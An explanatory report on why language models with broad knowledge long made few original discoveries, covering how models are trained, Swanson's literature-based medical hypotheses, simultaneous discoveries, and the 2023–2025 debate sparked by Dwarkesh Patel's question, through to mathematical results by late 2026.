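# Why language models with encyclopedic knowledge made few original discoveries, and where that has changed

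## The puzzle and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The training text includes much of the published scientific literature, so one model can answer questions about both crystallography and the diseases of sheep, a range no human specialist has. For years, though, the models added almost nothing to that literature. In the August 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked his guest why systems that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery".

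As of December 2026, the puzzle remains for some kinds of discovery but not for others. The clearest change is in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about the prime numbers. This was the latest of several such results in a year that Pagel (2026) looks back on in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, searched public records of discovery for a change of pace. It found a sharp rise in the number of software flaws that people find, a milder rise in mathematical results, and no clear change in how quickly algorithms get faster. Models are further behind in ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily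 work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. An explanation of the early lack of discoveries therefore also has to account for the fields where models now make them.

### How people build and run a language model

A model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts these weights in stages, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) lists in order.

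Pretraining is the first and largest. The training program takes a passage from the collected text and, at every position, uses the current weights to compute a probability for each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then shifts the weights slightly, so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, the quantity it drives down is

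$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining stores facts in a model's weights because they improve its predictions. A model that continues "ethanol boils at" with the right number scores better than one that guesses. But the training objective scores only predictions of existing text, so it doesn't directly reward finding a true statement that nobody has written. Any ability a pretrained model has to find such statements is a by-product of learning to predict.

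A pretrained model merely continues text, and may continue a question with three more questions. So developers next train it on curated pairs of requests and good responses, and after that they turn to reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, something scores them, and the program shifts the weights towards answers like the high-scoring ones. The goal, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) formulates it, is to raise

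$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,],$$

the average reward $r$ over questions $q$ from a training set $D$ and answers $o$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ gives to them. The formula stays the same wherever the reward comes from. What the model learns to do depends heavily on where it comes from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. This works for qualities that have no answer key, such as tact or clarity, but it ties the reward to what the raters can appreciate. The economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) that models with human judgement as their ground truth can therefore match experts but seldom outdo them.

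Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers can be checked. The reward depends on a rule, such as whether the answer matches the known solution or whether the code passes its tests. One common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, each with a weight of +0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, each with a weight of −0.25. When all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs an occasional success.

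It also needs a verifier, a procedure that decides quickly, cheaply and reliably whether a proposed answer is right. Lean, the language of Alpöge's proof, comes with a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. A stopwatch can verify that one program runs faster than another. An eight-week drug trial on mice doesn't qualify, even when its result is sound, because it is slow and expensive. A referee's opinion of a manuscript costs less but is much less reliable, so it doesn't qualify either. Developers were still combining these stages in 2026. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the result of long-term bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its makers intend).

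A model's weights stop changing when training ends. In use, the model can draw on any text before it, including a paper the user has just uploaded or its own earlier replies, but this doesn't change the weights, and the next conversation starts from the same place. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares this to amnesia but points out that it isn't technically necessary, since a long-standing technique called dynamic evaluation updates the weights during use. Lasting change of this sort, in what a system knows or can do as it works, is called continual learning.

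Written reasoning, or "chain of thought" in the literature, is the intermediate steps that a model in use writes out before its answer. A model that must give the product of 17 and 24 at once can do very little computation to find it. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, both numbers become part of the text it continues from, and it only has to add them. Similarly, once the model has written down a fact, the next step can use it directly.

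An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It might edit a program, run the tests, read the error message and edit again, for minutes or for days. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that prompts it repeatedly, stores its output and selects among its attempts. Selecting among many attempts can help a lot. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. Real attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower, and a success is of little use unless a verifier can find it among the failures. Consistent with this, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, and did markedly worse elsewhere.

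### Four kinds of discovery

METR counts any advance in public knowledge, including a faster algorithm, as a discovery. This report uses the word in nearly the same way, to mean a true finding that was not previously public knowledge. It distinguishes four kinds of discovery.

A connection joins published facts that nobody had put together. Suppose a vet's records show that a dog falls ill on Mondays, and the gardener's invoices show that he sprays the lawn on Sundays. Anyone in the house could read both, but nobody has compared them. A solution to a stated problem answers a question that people were already asking, such as how to get a sofa round the bend in the stairs. A new question is one that nobody had thought to ask. For example, a family that has paid its heating bills for years might wonder why the bill is highest in the month when they are all away. A new concept gives people a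 different way of sorting what they see. Sleeping badly after a flight, feeling dull in the afternoon and having no appetite at dinner could pass for separate complaints until the concept of jet lag explains them all as effects of a body clock out of step with local time.

A single result can combine these kinds. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华网) reports in *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026) that an OpenAI model made progress on an old question about distances between points in the plane by using methods from algebraic number theory. The solution contained a connection that human researchers had missed.

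They differ most in how people can tell whether an attempt has worked. A stated problem, such as getting the sofa upstairs, often has a test before it has an answer. A connection needs a test of its own, such as keeping the dog off the lawn for a few weeks. A good question has no right answer to compare it with, and a concept may need years of use before people can say whether it was worth having. METR observes that most scientists' work has no single score and that their peers judge it on qualitative grounds; the problems that do have a score are generally those that are easy to validate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's point that training by reinforcement learning is hard where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

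Even some people who rate language models highly doubt whether they can form new concepts. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley thinks that models can generate a great deal of new knowledge by combining existing concepts, but that their training may leave them unable to form radically new ones.

### Four stages between an idea and a discovery

A discovery has to pass four stages. A person or machine produces an idea, selects it as worth pursuing, and tests it, and then other people recognise the result as true and new. If any stage fails, no discovery is recorded, and the failures look similar from the outside. Much of the disagreement about language models is over which stage fails.

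In his 2023 answer to Patel, Amodei attributed the problem to production. He thought the models had the facts but fell slightly short of the skill needed to combine them. Gwern also focuses on production, but suspects the lack of idle thought as well as the fixed weights. A model runs only when someone sends it a request, and people rarely ask it to compare two facts unless they already suspect a link. Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, was more concerned with new questions than with connections. According to a summary of his argument on Slashdot in March 2025, the field is creating "overly compliant helpers", which fill in the blanks between known facts but do not ask the unexpected questions that open lines of research.

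Selecting good ideas is hard because there are so many candidates and almost all of them are worthless. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and a critic passes 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad. About 111 bad ideas will then get through for each good one. A sound proof checker passes no false proofs, however many the model submits. Where no such verifier exists, selection depends on research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Those who think models lack it can cite an exercise in METR's November 2026 update, which Newsroom America also describes, in which models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. The exercise covered one kind of task and used one group of judges, so it is suggestive at most.

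Others expect testing to be the bottleneck, since even an automated biologist would have to wait for laboratory experiments. Cunningham replies that this depends on the subject. Nothing replaces collecting data when an outcome depends on a great many factors with no simple pattern behind them, but harder thinking can achieve a lot without new experiments when the underlying structure is simple. Cunningham notes that many subjects that seemed to lack a simple structure turned out to have one.

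A model can make a discovery that goes unrecognized. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are making discoveries and keeping them confidential, and conceivable that AI made uncredited contributions to some public advances. The economist Alex Tabarrok went further in 2023, quipping that the models had already made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". He repeated the line with less confidence in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* in February 2025.

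What we should expect as models improve depends on which stage of discovery fails. If models lacked only skill in producing ideas, better models should have brought discoveries in most fields at around the same time. If the trouble lay in selection and testing, discoveries should have come first where results are easy to check. The record of 2026 looks more like the second pattern, but the fit is imperfect. An algorithm's speed is very easy to measure, yet METR found no clear acceleration in progress on faster algorithms, and was puzzled by it. Its possible explanations include that people may have spent far more money on hunting for security flaws, and that companies may be keeping their faster algorithms to themselves, in which case the discoveries exist and only recognition has failed.

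## 1986 to 2022: how often people joined scattered findings

Patel's question assumes that a person who knew as much as a language model would make new connections. No such person exists, but history shows what people did with the knowledge they had. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago is the best-documented case of someone who looked for connections on purpose. He was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out. From 1986 he nevertheless published medical hypotheses put together entirely from other people's articles.

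### Fish oil and magnesium

Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. He later said he came upon it by accident. *EpiphaNet* retraces the search. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then looked through titles on these properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, add that the patients' platelets tend to clump and that fish oil reduces clumping. The argument drew on 34 articles about Raynaud's and the blood, along with 25 about fish oil. The two groups of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help.

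Swanson turned this into a general procedure, the A-B-C scheme:

1. Choose a problem A, such as Raynaud's, and collect the articles about it.
2. List the things B that those articles associate with A, such as thick blood.
3. Search for articles about each B that don't mention A, and note what else, C, affects B. Fish oil is one such C.
4. Check that no article already connects A with C.
5. Propose that C affects A, and have somebody test it.

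In 1988 Swanson published a second case, with eleven links between migraine and magnesium. For example, drugs that block calcium from entering cells can prevent migraine, and magnesium also blocks it. People with epilepsy are more likely to have migraines, and a lack of magnesium can bring on seizures. No single link would persuade a doctor, so the case for magnesium depended on all eleven together. The idea was not entirely new, since the physiologist Burton Altura had published a paper in 1985 on magnesium as a calcium blocker and what this might mean for migraine. Swanson's title called the connections "neglected", which seems accurate.

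Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients fish-oil or olive-oil capsules and timed how long blood kept flowing to a finger in the cold. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson wrote to an information science journal that the result supported his main point. But in the trial's abstract, the researchers give their own physiological reason for trying fish oil, so they may have had the idea independently.

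Few people followed this up. Wren searched for papers on Raynaud's and fish oil and found five, as reported in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004). Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and the fifth reported no significant effect in patients with a blood disorder that can cause Raynaud's. *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon*, from the reference publisher EBSCO, describes the evidence as preliminary.

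Magnesium has had many more trials, with mixed results. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reports that magnesium in the brain was low during attacks, as Swanson's hypothesis would suggest. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients took 600 mg of magnesium or a placebo daily for 12 weeks. By the final four weeks, the frequency of attacks had fallen by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with the placebo. Later reviewers disagreed about how much such trials prove. Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium and Migraine*, compared eight reviews of the evidence, three of which reported no clear benefit. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, estimated that magnesium prevents 0.82 attacks a month, but their 95% interval runs from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more. They did find that it made attacks less severe.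 Cochrane, which produces many of medicine's standard evidence reviews, published a plan for its own review, *Magnesium supplementation for migraine prophylaxis*, only in November 2025.

Patel also used the magnesium example as the human benchmark in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 podcast episode, saying that the supplements had "cured a lot of migraines". The trials support the weaker claim that magnesium probably helps some patients somewhat. A language model that produced a hypothesis of this quality in 2023 might not have received credit for a discovery.

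### Why true links are hard to pick out

Swanson found his early cases mostly by hand. In the 1990s he and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser built a program called Arrowsmith to help. In a closed search, the user names both A and C, and the program lists the terms that link them. In an open search, the user names only A, and the program proposes C.

Open search involves too many combinations for a person to check. A set of $n$ concepts contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 30,000 medical concepts make about 450 million pairs. At one minute per pair, a person working without breaks would need roughly 850 years. If a finding takes three concepts instead of two, there are about 4.5 trillion combinations.

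Looking only at pairs with a linking B between them hardly helps. Wren processed 12.9 million records from the medical database MEDLINE, counting two concepts as directly linked if any record mentioned both, and found 10.9 million links among 112,805 concepts. That is less than 0.2% of the possible pairs, but still an average of about 190 links per concept. Some concepts have far more, such as "blood", a word that occurs in 17.5% of the records. Almost any concept is therefore two steps from most of the others, so the existence of an A-B-C chain is nearly worthless as evidence.

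So the programs filter and rank. Thilakaratne and colleagues describe the usual filters, which include lists of uninformative words (Arrowsmith's had about 9,500 by 2006) and restrictions to a category such as drugs or genes. The simplest ranking counts how many Bs link A to each C. This favours very general terms, so Wren measured how much more often two terms appear together than chance predicts:

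$$M(A,B) = \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}.$$

If A and B each appear in 10% of records and are unrelated, they should appear together in 1%, which gives a score of 1. If they appear together in 3%, the score is 3. Wren treated each A-B-C chain as only as strong as its weaker link, giving it the lower of its two scores, and then averaged over all the chains between A and C.

The refined score worked much better than counting on established relationships, but worse on Swanson's discoveries. Counting ranked fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine, while the refined score ranked them 1,512th and 458th. A researcher who spent an hour on each candidate, 40 hours a week, would take about six months to reach fish oil using the ranking by counting, and would still have no evidence that it was more promising than the thousand candidates above it.

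Other programs have ranked magnesium near the top. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a test that used only records from before 1988. The program started with 2,898 linking concepts, about half of them useful under one ranking rule. After filtering, 61 remained, 53 of them useful, and magnesium ranked first. Earlier methods had ranked it between 5th and 12th. But the designers of all these programs knew the answer and could adjust their filters until it appeared, so a good rank for magnesium is weak evidence of how a program would rank a discovery that nobody has made.

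Perhaps no ranking can solve this. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues write that the further a hypothesis departs from what people already know, the more interesting it is and the less likely to be true. If one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar steroid probably will too, but every specialist would have thought of that. Thilakaratne and colleagues say that programs which rank by similarity tend to find only incremental discoveries. The links also leave out information. "A affects B" may hold only at a high dose, or only in rats, so a chain of such statements can fail at any point. In *Enriched knowledge representation in biological fields*, a 2025 study of Alzheimer's disease, Pu, Beck and Verspoor were still tracing errors to these pairwise links.

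After more than thirty years, the field had produced few discoveries. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups and a few others, some of which had passed an experimental test. A database search for the field's name returned 1,928 publications up to 2021, or about 77 for each hypothesis. Most of the research concerned methods, so most of these publications shouldn't be counted as failed attempts at discovery. Low uptake also held the field back. The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature* reported that biomedical researchers were slow to adopt Swanson's program, and Smalheiser and colleagues note that most of the work appeared at venues they don't attend.

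### How often people find what is there to be found

Swanson's cases can't show how many connections people miss, since nobody has a list of the missed ones. Simultaneous discoveries offer an indirect clue, such as calculus by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection by Darwin and Wallace. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) counted how many people had made each of 264 such discoveries. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) compared Merton's counts with a simple model in which 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Each apple gets one hand on average, and the share that get exactly $k$ hands is about $e^{-1}/k!$.

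| People who made the discovery | Merton's count | Price's model, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |

The fit is surprisingly close, and it implies that people miss more than a third of the discoveries that are ready to be made at a given time. I wouldn't rely much on that figure.

Merton did not choose his cases at random, some discoveries are easier to make than others, and people stop looking for a discovery once they hear that someone else has made it.

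Some findings go unused for decades after publication. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and botanists took them up in 1900. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for similar cases. They found no sharp line between papers with delayed recognition and ordinary ones. Many of the most delayed papers had become important in a field other than their own. For instance, a 1958 method for making graphite oxide drew much of its attention only after physicists isolated graphene in 2004.

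Late inventions are harder to interpret, because in hindsight it is easy to forget what they required. The historian Anton Howes often cites the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, as an example of one that seems overdue. It sped up weaving, a craft thousands of years old, and needed little more than wood and string. A practical bicycle needed good roads and cheap, precise metal parts, so it is less clearly overdue, even though Karl von Drais built its two-wheeled forerunner only in 1817.

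Specialisation makes it less likely that one person will know two findings that could be joined. As a field grows, newcomers must study longer or learn a narrower part of it, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Jones found in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that the age at which Nobel laureates and noted inventors did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi had earlier found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 in 45 years.

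The same amount of progress also takes more researchers than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured research productivity by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers behind them. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Critics dispute the measure's assumption that steady percentage growth represents a constant output of ideas. The decline could also mean that the easy discoveries are gone. But if specialisation is part of the cause, a language model that has read every field should have an advantage, which makes the early lack of discoveries more puzzling.

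### What a fair comparison would count

Whether models did badly depends on whether they are compared with one researcher or with the whole scientific profession. Most researchers never publish a connection like Swanson's, so a model that had found none did no worse than most of them. But a model can run as thousands of copies at once, and counting them all as one researcher is arbitrary. Compared with the whole profession, the models of 2023 had contributed almost nothing.

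Patel compares people and models by discoveries per fact known, the comparison least favourable to models. A specialist who knows 300 of the 30,000 medical concepts knows 1% of them, but only 44,850 of the possible pairs, or about one in 10,000. A model that knows all the concepts has about 10,000 times as many chances to find a connection. The blogger Scott Alexander replied, roughly, that people overlook nearly every connection within their reach. Even if they do, a model that overlooked connections at the same rate should have found a great many.

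The early evidence is much weaker on the success rate per attempt. Nobody recorded how many chains Swanson followed to a dead end, and few people had asked a model to search systematically. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% bound, and 3% would be an excellent rate for surprising medical hypotheses. A fair test would give people and models the same articles and the same time, with judges who didn't know which hypotheses came from models. Swanson's own cases would work only for a model trained solely on text written before 1986, because current models have read about them.

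Models are faster than people at producing candidates. At ten seconds per pair, 1,000 copies of a model working at once would get through all 450 million pairs in 52 days, while a reader who never slept would need 850 years. But the search would take about 1.25 million hours of machine time, and a specialist with a good hunch might need only a few weeks.

Whether a model or a person is better value depends on how much it costs to test the candidates. At $50 an hour, people would charge $375 million to spend a minute on every pair. A model that wrote 200 tokens about each, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, would cost $90,000. If it passed one pair in 10,000, it would leave 45,000 candidates, and clinical trials at $1 million each would then cost $45 billion. The saving on the search is trivial compared with that, and a person who proposes three ideas, one of them good, is better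 value. In mathematics, a proof checker can test each candidate for almost no money, so a model can be cheaper than people even if almost all of its attempts fail.

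## August 2023 to spring 2025: the question and its first answers

In August 2023, Patel put his question to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, using an example from medicine. He said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much as a language model would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei agreed that the models had made no big discoveries. He said they did show ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, and made the sort of connections that an ordinary person makes. But he thought their skill was still too low. Another podcast host had recently given them a B or a B minus, and Amodei expected the grade to rise as companies trained larger models on more data. He admitted that he couldn't really explain why their huge advantage in knowledge hadn't already made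 up for their lack of skill, but he guessed that discovery takes a lot of both. He thought knowledge matters more in biology than in physics, where someone has to think up a formula, and that models were "just on the cusp" of putting their biological facts together.

Amodei had some evidence for this. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, testing whether models could help someone carry out a biological attack. Some of the necessary steps are scattered across several textbooks, and others aren't in any textbook. The models usually failed to supply these steps but sometimes succeeded.

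He also described how models learn arithmetic. Long before a model starts getting a sum right, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If discovery works in the same way, a model could improve a great deal before it discovers anything. A thousand attempts have a 0.1% chance of producing a success if each has a one-in-a-million chance, and a 63% chance if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. This made Amodei's answer hard to test in 2023, because one would expect no discoveries whether the models were close to making them or far from it.

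Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked what Amodei would blame if larger models stopped getting better. Amodei thought this unlikely, but said he would blame next-word prediction, because a few rare tokens matter far more than the rest and training might neglect them. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one of them. If the model raises its probability for that token from 10% to 90%, the training loss falls by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If it instead multiplies its probability for each of the other 999 tokens by 1.01, the loss falls by about 9.9. So slightly better predictions of the phrasing can reduce the loss more than a much better prediction of the step that makes the proof work. Amodei would then have turned to some form of reinforcement learning, which he expected to be slower because somebody has to design the reward.

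Others soon offered this as the answer to Patel's question. The writer Noah Carl recounts that when Patel posted the question on Twitter, the most popular reply came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT. Michaud speculated that the algorithms behind higher cognition may not be the best way for a model to reduce its prediction loss. Few people who replied disputed that the models had made no discoveries, but Carl did when Patel posted the question again in February 2025. He cited a study in which AI had produced 35 of the 40 best product ideas and Wharton business students the other five. He later thought this was a poor answer, because a business idea that may never work isn't a scientific discovery.

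Patel's own verdict, which Tabarrok relayed on Marginal Revolution that month, was that nobody had given a good answer.

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, Patel discussed the puzzle with two researchers at Anthropic. Sholto Douglas said that pretraining gives models flexible general knowledge but not necessarily the skills that people learn during a PhD. To learn those, models would need a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks similar to research, and he didn't think the field had tried this at any scale. Trenton Bricken wondered whether the trouble was memory. People know they forget, so they summarise what they want to keep, and models had no chance to do this. Bricken also mentioned a person who never forgot anything and got too caught up in details to draw general lessons. If models have the same problem, Patel was wrong to expect that memorising more would lead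 to more discoveries.

### Whether people notice connections either

In April 2025, Scott Alexander appeared on Patel's podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, and defended his view that people overlook connections too. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any of them notice that all four come from an old word for luck, though it seems obvious once somebody points it out. Alexander argued that checking a connection is much easier than finding it. Checking still takes some care, because many words that look related aren't. "Isle" and "island", for example, have separate origins.

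Patel replied with the case of David Anthony, an archaeologist who used shared words to trace the origin of a language family. English "wheel", Greek *kyklos* and Sanskrit *chakra* all descend from one older word. People have had wheeled vehicles for only about 6,000 years, so the ancestral language must have been spoken within that time. Anthony argued that its speakers lived on the steppe north of the Black Sea. About a decade later, geneticists found ancient DNA evidence pointing to the Yamnaya, who herded animals there.

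Alexander thought that Anthony had spent years thinking about the subject until a few Indian and European words probably came together in his mind, rather than searching through everything he knew. The history supports Alexander. The archaeologist Marija Gimbutas had proposed a homeland on the steppe in 1956, and linguists were comparing the words for "wheel" long before Anthony wrote. Anthony assembled a strong case from many kinds of evidence, which is impressive but isn't the sudden connection between two memorised facts that Patel was asking about.

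Alexander thought people have good heuristics. The mind discards most absurd combinations before anyone becomes aware of them, so the ideas that surface are at least plausible. A model would need a substitute, and he imagined a scaffold that has the model compare every pair of words it knows, write down the pairs that sound alike, and think harder when many similar words appear on the list. He didn't believe anyone had tried this, and he expected a first attempt to run into the same explosion of combinations that made open searches of the medical literature so hard.

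Alexander compared the process to a chess engine, which uses heuristics to choose promising moves and then examines them more deeply. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because a chess engine can test its heuristics by playing games to the end, while a model has no comparable way to check whether two words really share a root.

### Kokotajlo's three questions

Kokotajlo was wary of explanations that implied the whole approach was hopeless, because new models had often overcome such limits within a year or two. He asked three questions.

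Kokotajlo asked whether anyone had tried three ways of getting models to make new connections. The first was to build a scaffold that made them look for connections. He thought that mostly no one had seriously done this, although Patel believed that Google DeepMind had tried. The second was to make the model bigger. Companies had done so to some extent, without success so far, but a still larger model might notice more. The third, to which Kokotajlo gave the most weight, was to train a model to make connections. He said that when a model can't do something, it often helps to ask whether its training ever rewarded doing it, and pretraining gives little reward for making new connections.

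Patel objected that the ability would be enormously valuable, so companies would already have trained for it if they could. Kokotajlo answered that a training environment for scientific discovery would be very hard to build. Patel said that might be a reason to expect slower progress. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander had just published with colleagues, companies overcome this difficulty by automating programming first. The automated programmers lack research taste, but they do the routine work so quickly that researchers can fix the remaining weaknesses sooner.

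Each of Kokotajlo's questions could be tested with an experiment. If the models of 2025 lacked only a scaffold, someone could have got discoveries out of them by building a better program around them. If size was the problem, the next generation should have made discoveries without special training. If training was the problem, a model of the same size should have improved once its rewards changed. Companies later changed all three together, so we can't tell from the successes of 2026 alone which change mattered most.

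The models' breadth could help people work in unfamiliar fields well before the models made discoveries there themselves. A senior AI researcher told Patel he estimated that models saved him four to eight hours a week in areas he knew well, but about 24 hours a week in areas he didn't. Kokotajlo thought this was because much of the work in an unfamiliar area is looking things up, and the models had been trained on all that material.

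Patel ended by pointing out that his question could support either a sceptic or an enthusiast. If the models made no discoveries because they lacked general intelligence, a system that gained it would also have all of human knowledge memorised, an advantage no person has ever had. Such a system could arrive much more abruptly than a forecaster would otherwise expect. Kokotajlo agreed that *AI 2027* had largely left this out and might be too slow as a result.

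### A search for counterexamples

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought this claim was probably too strong and asked the site's readers for counterexamples.

Demski began with a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work and had found no solution online. A language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had copied it, but he kept searching and never found a source. Demski drew only a weak conclusion from this, and even that may be too strong. The story had no names or transcript, and an idea that a chemist can't find with a search engine may still be in a textbook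 in the model's training data.

He also had a theoretical reason to expect such cases. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no single training example revealed this. So models can work out some facts that their training text never states. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, and Demski accepted that the experiment left open whether models do this with facts nobody knows.

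Another candidate came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who studies why T cells, which attack tumours, become exhausted. He had asked OpenAI's model o1-pro for ideas inspired by video games in which players fight until one is left. It suggested, among other things, that current therapies may exhaust T cells by stimulating them too often. Unutmaz, who knows the field well, was delighted, but he was also an early tester and avid fan of OpenAI's models. Other readers asked whether the suggestion had solved anything or even worked. The idea wasn't wholly new either, since Evan Weber and colleagues had reported in *Science* in 2021 that a period of rest restored exhausted T cells.

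Someone else brought up a Google system that had given a team of microbiologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a result the team had not yet published. A sceptic replied that when the judges already know the answer, one of several guesses is likely to sound right. If each guess has a 20% chance of sounding right, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. Another reader found that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system. One defender still thought the result was impressive, as long as nobody had picked the five from a longer list, because guessing rarely solves a hard problem.

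The mathematical examples were easier to check, but readers disagreed about who deserved the credit. DeepMind's FunSearch found a record-sized solution to a problem about sets of points by having a model write millions of programs and keeping the best. One sceptic saw the model as just a component in a larger search. In a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, models suggested an interesting conjecture and, after the authors had proved it, found a more elegant proof. The models also wrote many wrong proofs, which the authors had to throw out.

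One reader defended this last case with an argument that applies to most of the others. Mathematicians also come up with several half-baked ideas, reject nearly all of them, and pursue a remaining one that leads somewhere unexpected. If a model suggests the ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, they are sharing work that one person usually does alone. People who give the person all the credit will see no progress until models can do all of the work, and will then be surprised by a sudden leap.

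This seems right about credit, but Wyeth could still reasonably say that models didn't do research on their own. He also said that a proof of any open conjecture would change his mind, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for that purpose. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily passes that test. Wyeth had begun to revise his view well before that proof, writing that he had underestimated how far models could get with written reasoning.

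In June 2025 the debate was still open. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) found no case of a language model making a new conceptual discovery from its training text. It argued that correct new results are fairly easy to produce but important ones are hard to find, and that researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. It correctly predicted that the first successes would come in pure mathematics, because computers can verify proofs. It also expected AI's contribution to remain ambiguous for several years, but in mathematics the ambiguity lasted less than 18 months.

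### What each explanation predicted

According to most of these explanations, models fail at producing ideas, but the proposed remedies differ. The table also includes Thomas Wolf's complaint about "yes-men on servers", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025), and the explanation Gwern proposed later in 2025. Some of the predictions are implications that the explanations' proponents didn't state.

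| Explanation | Stage that fails | What had to change before discoveries came |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack skill (Amodei) | Production | Larger models, with biology likely to benefit early |
| Next-word prediction rewards the wrong things (Michaud, Douglas, Kokotajlo) | Production | Reinforcement learning on tasks like research, with success first where rewards are easy to define |
| Models manage memory badly or get lost in detail (Bricken) | Production | Better ways to store and condense what a model learns |
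| Models are too compliant (Wolf) | Production, especially of new questions | Training that rewards questioning what is already accepted |
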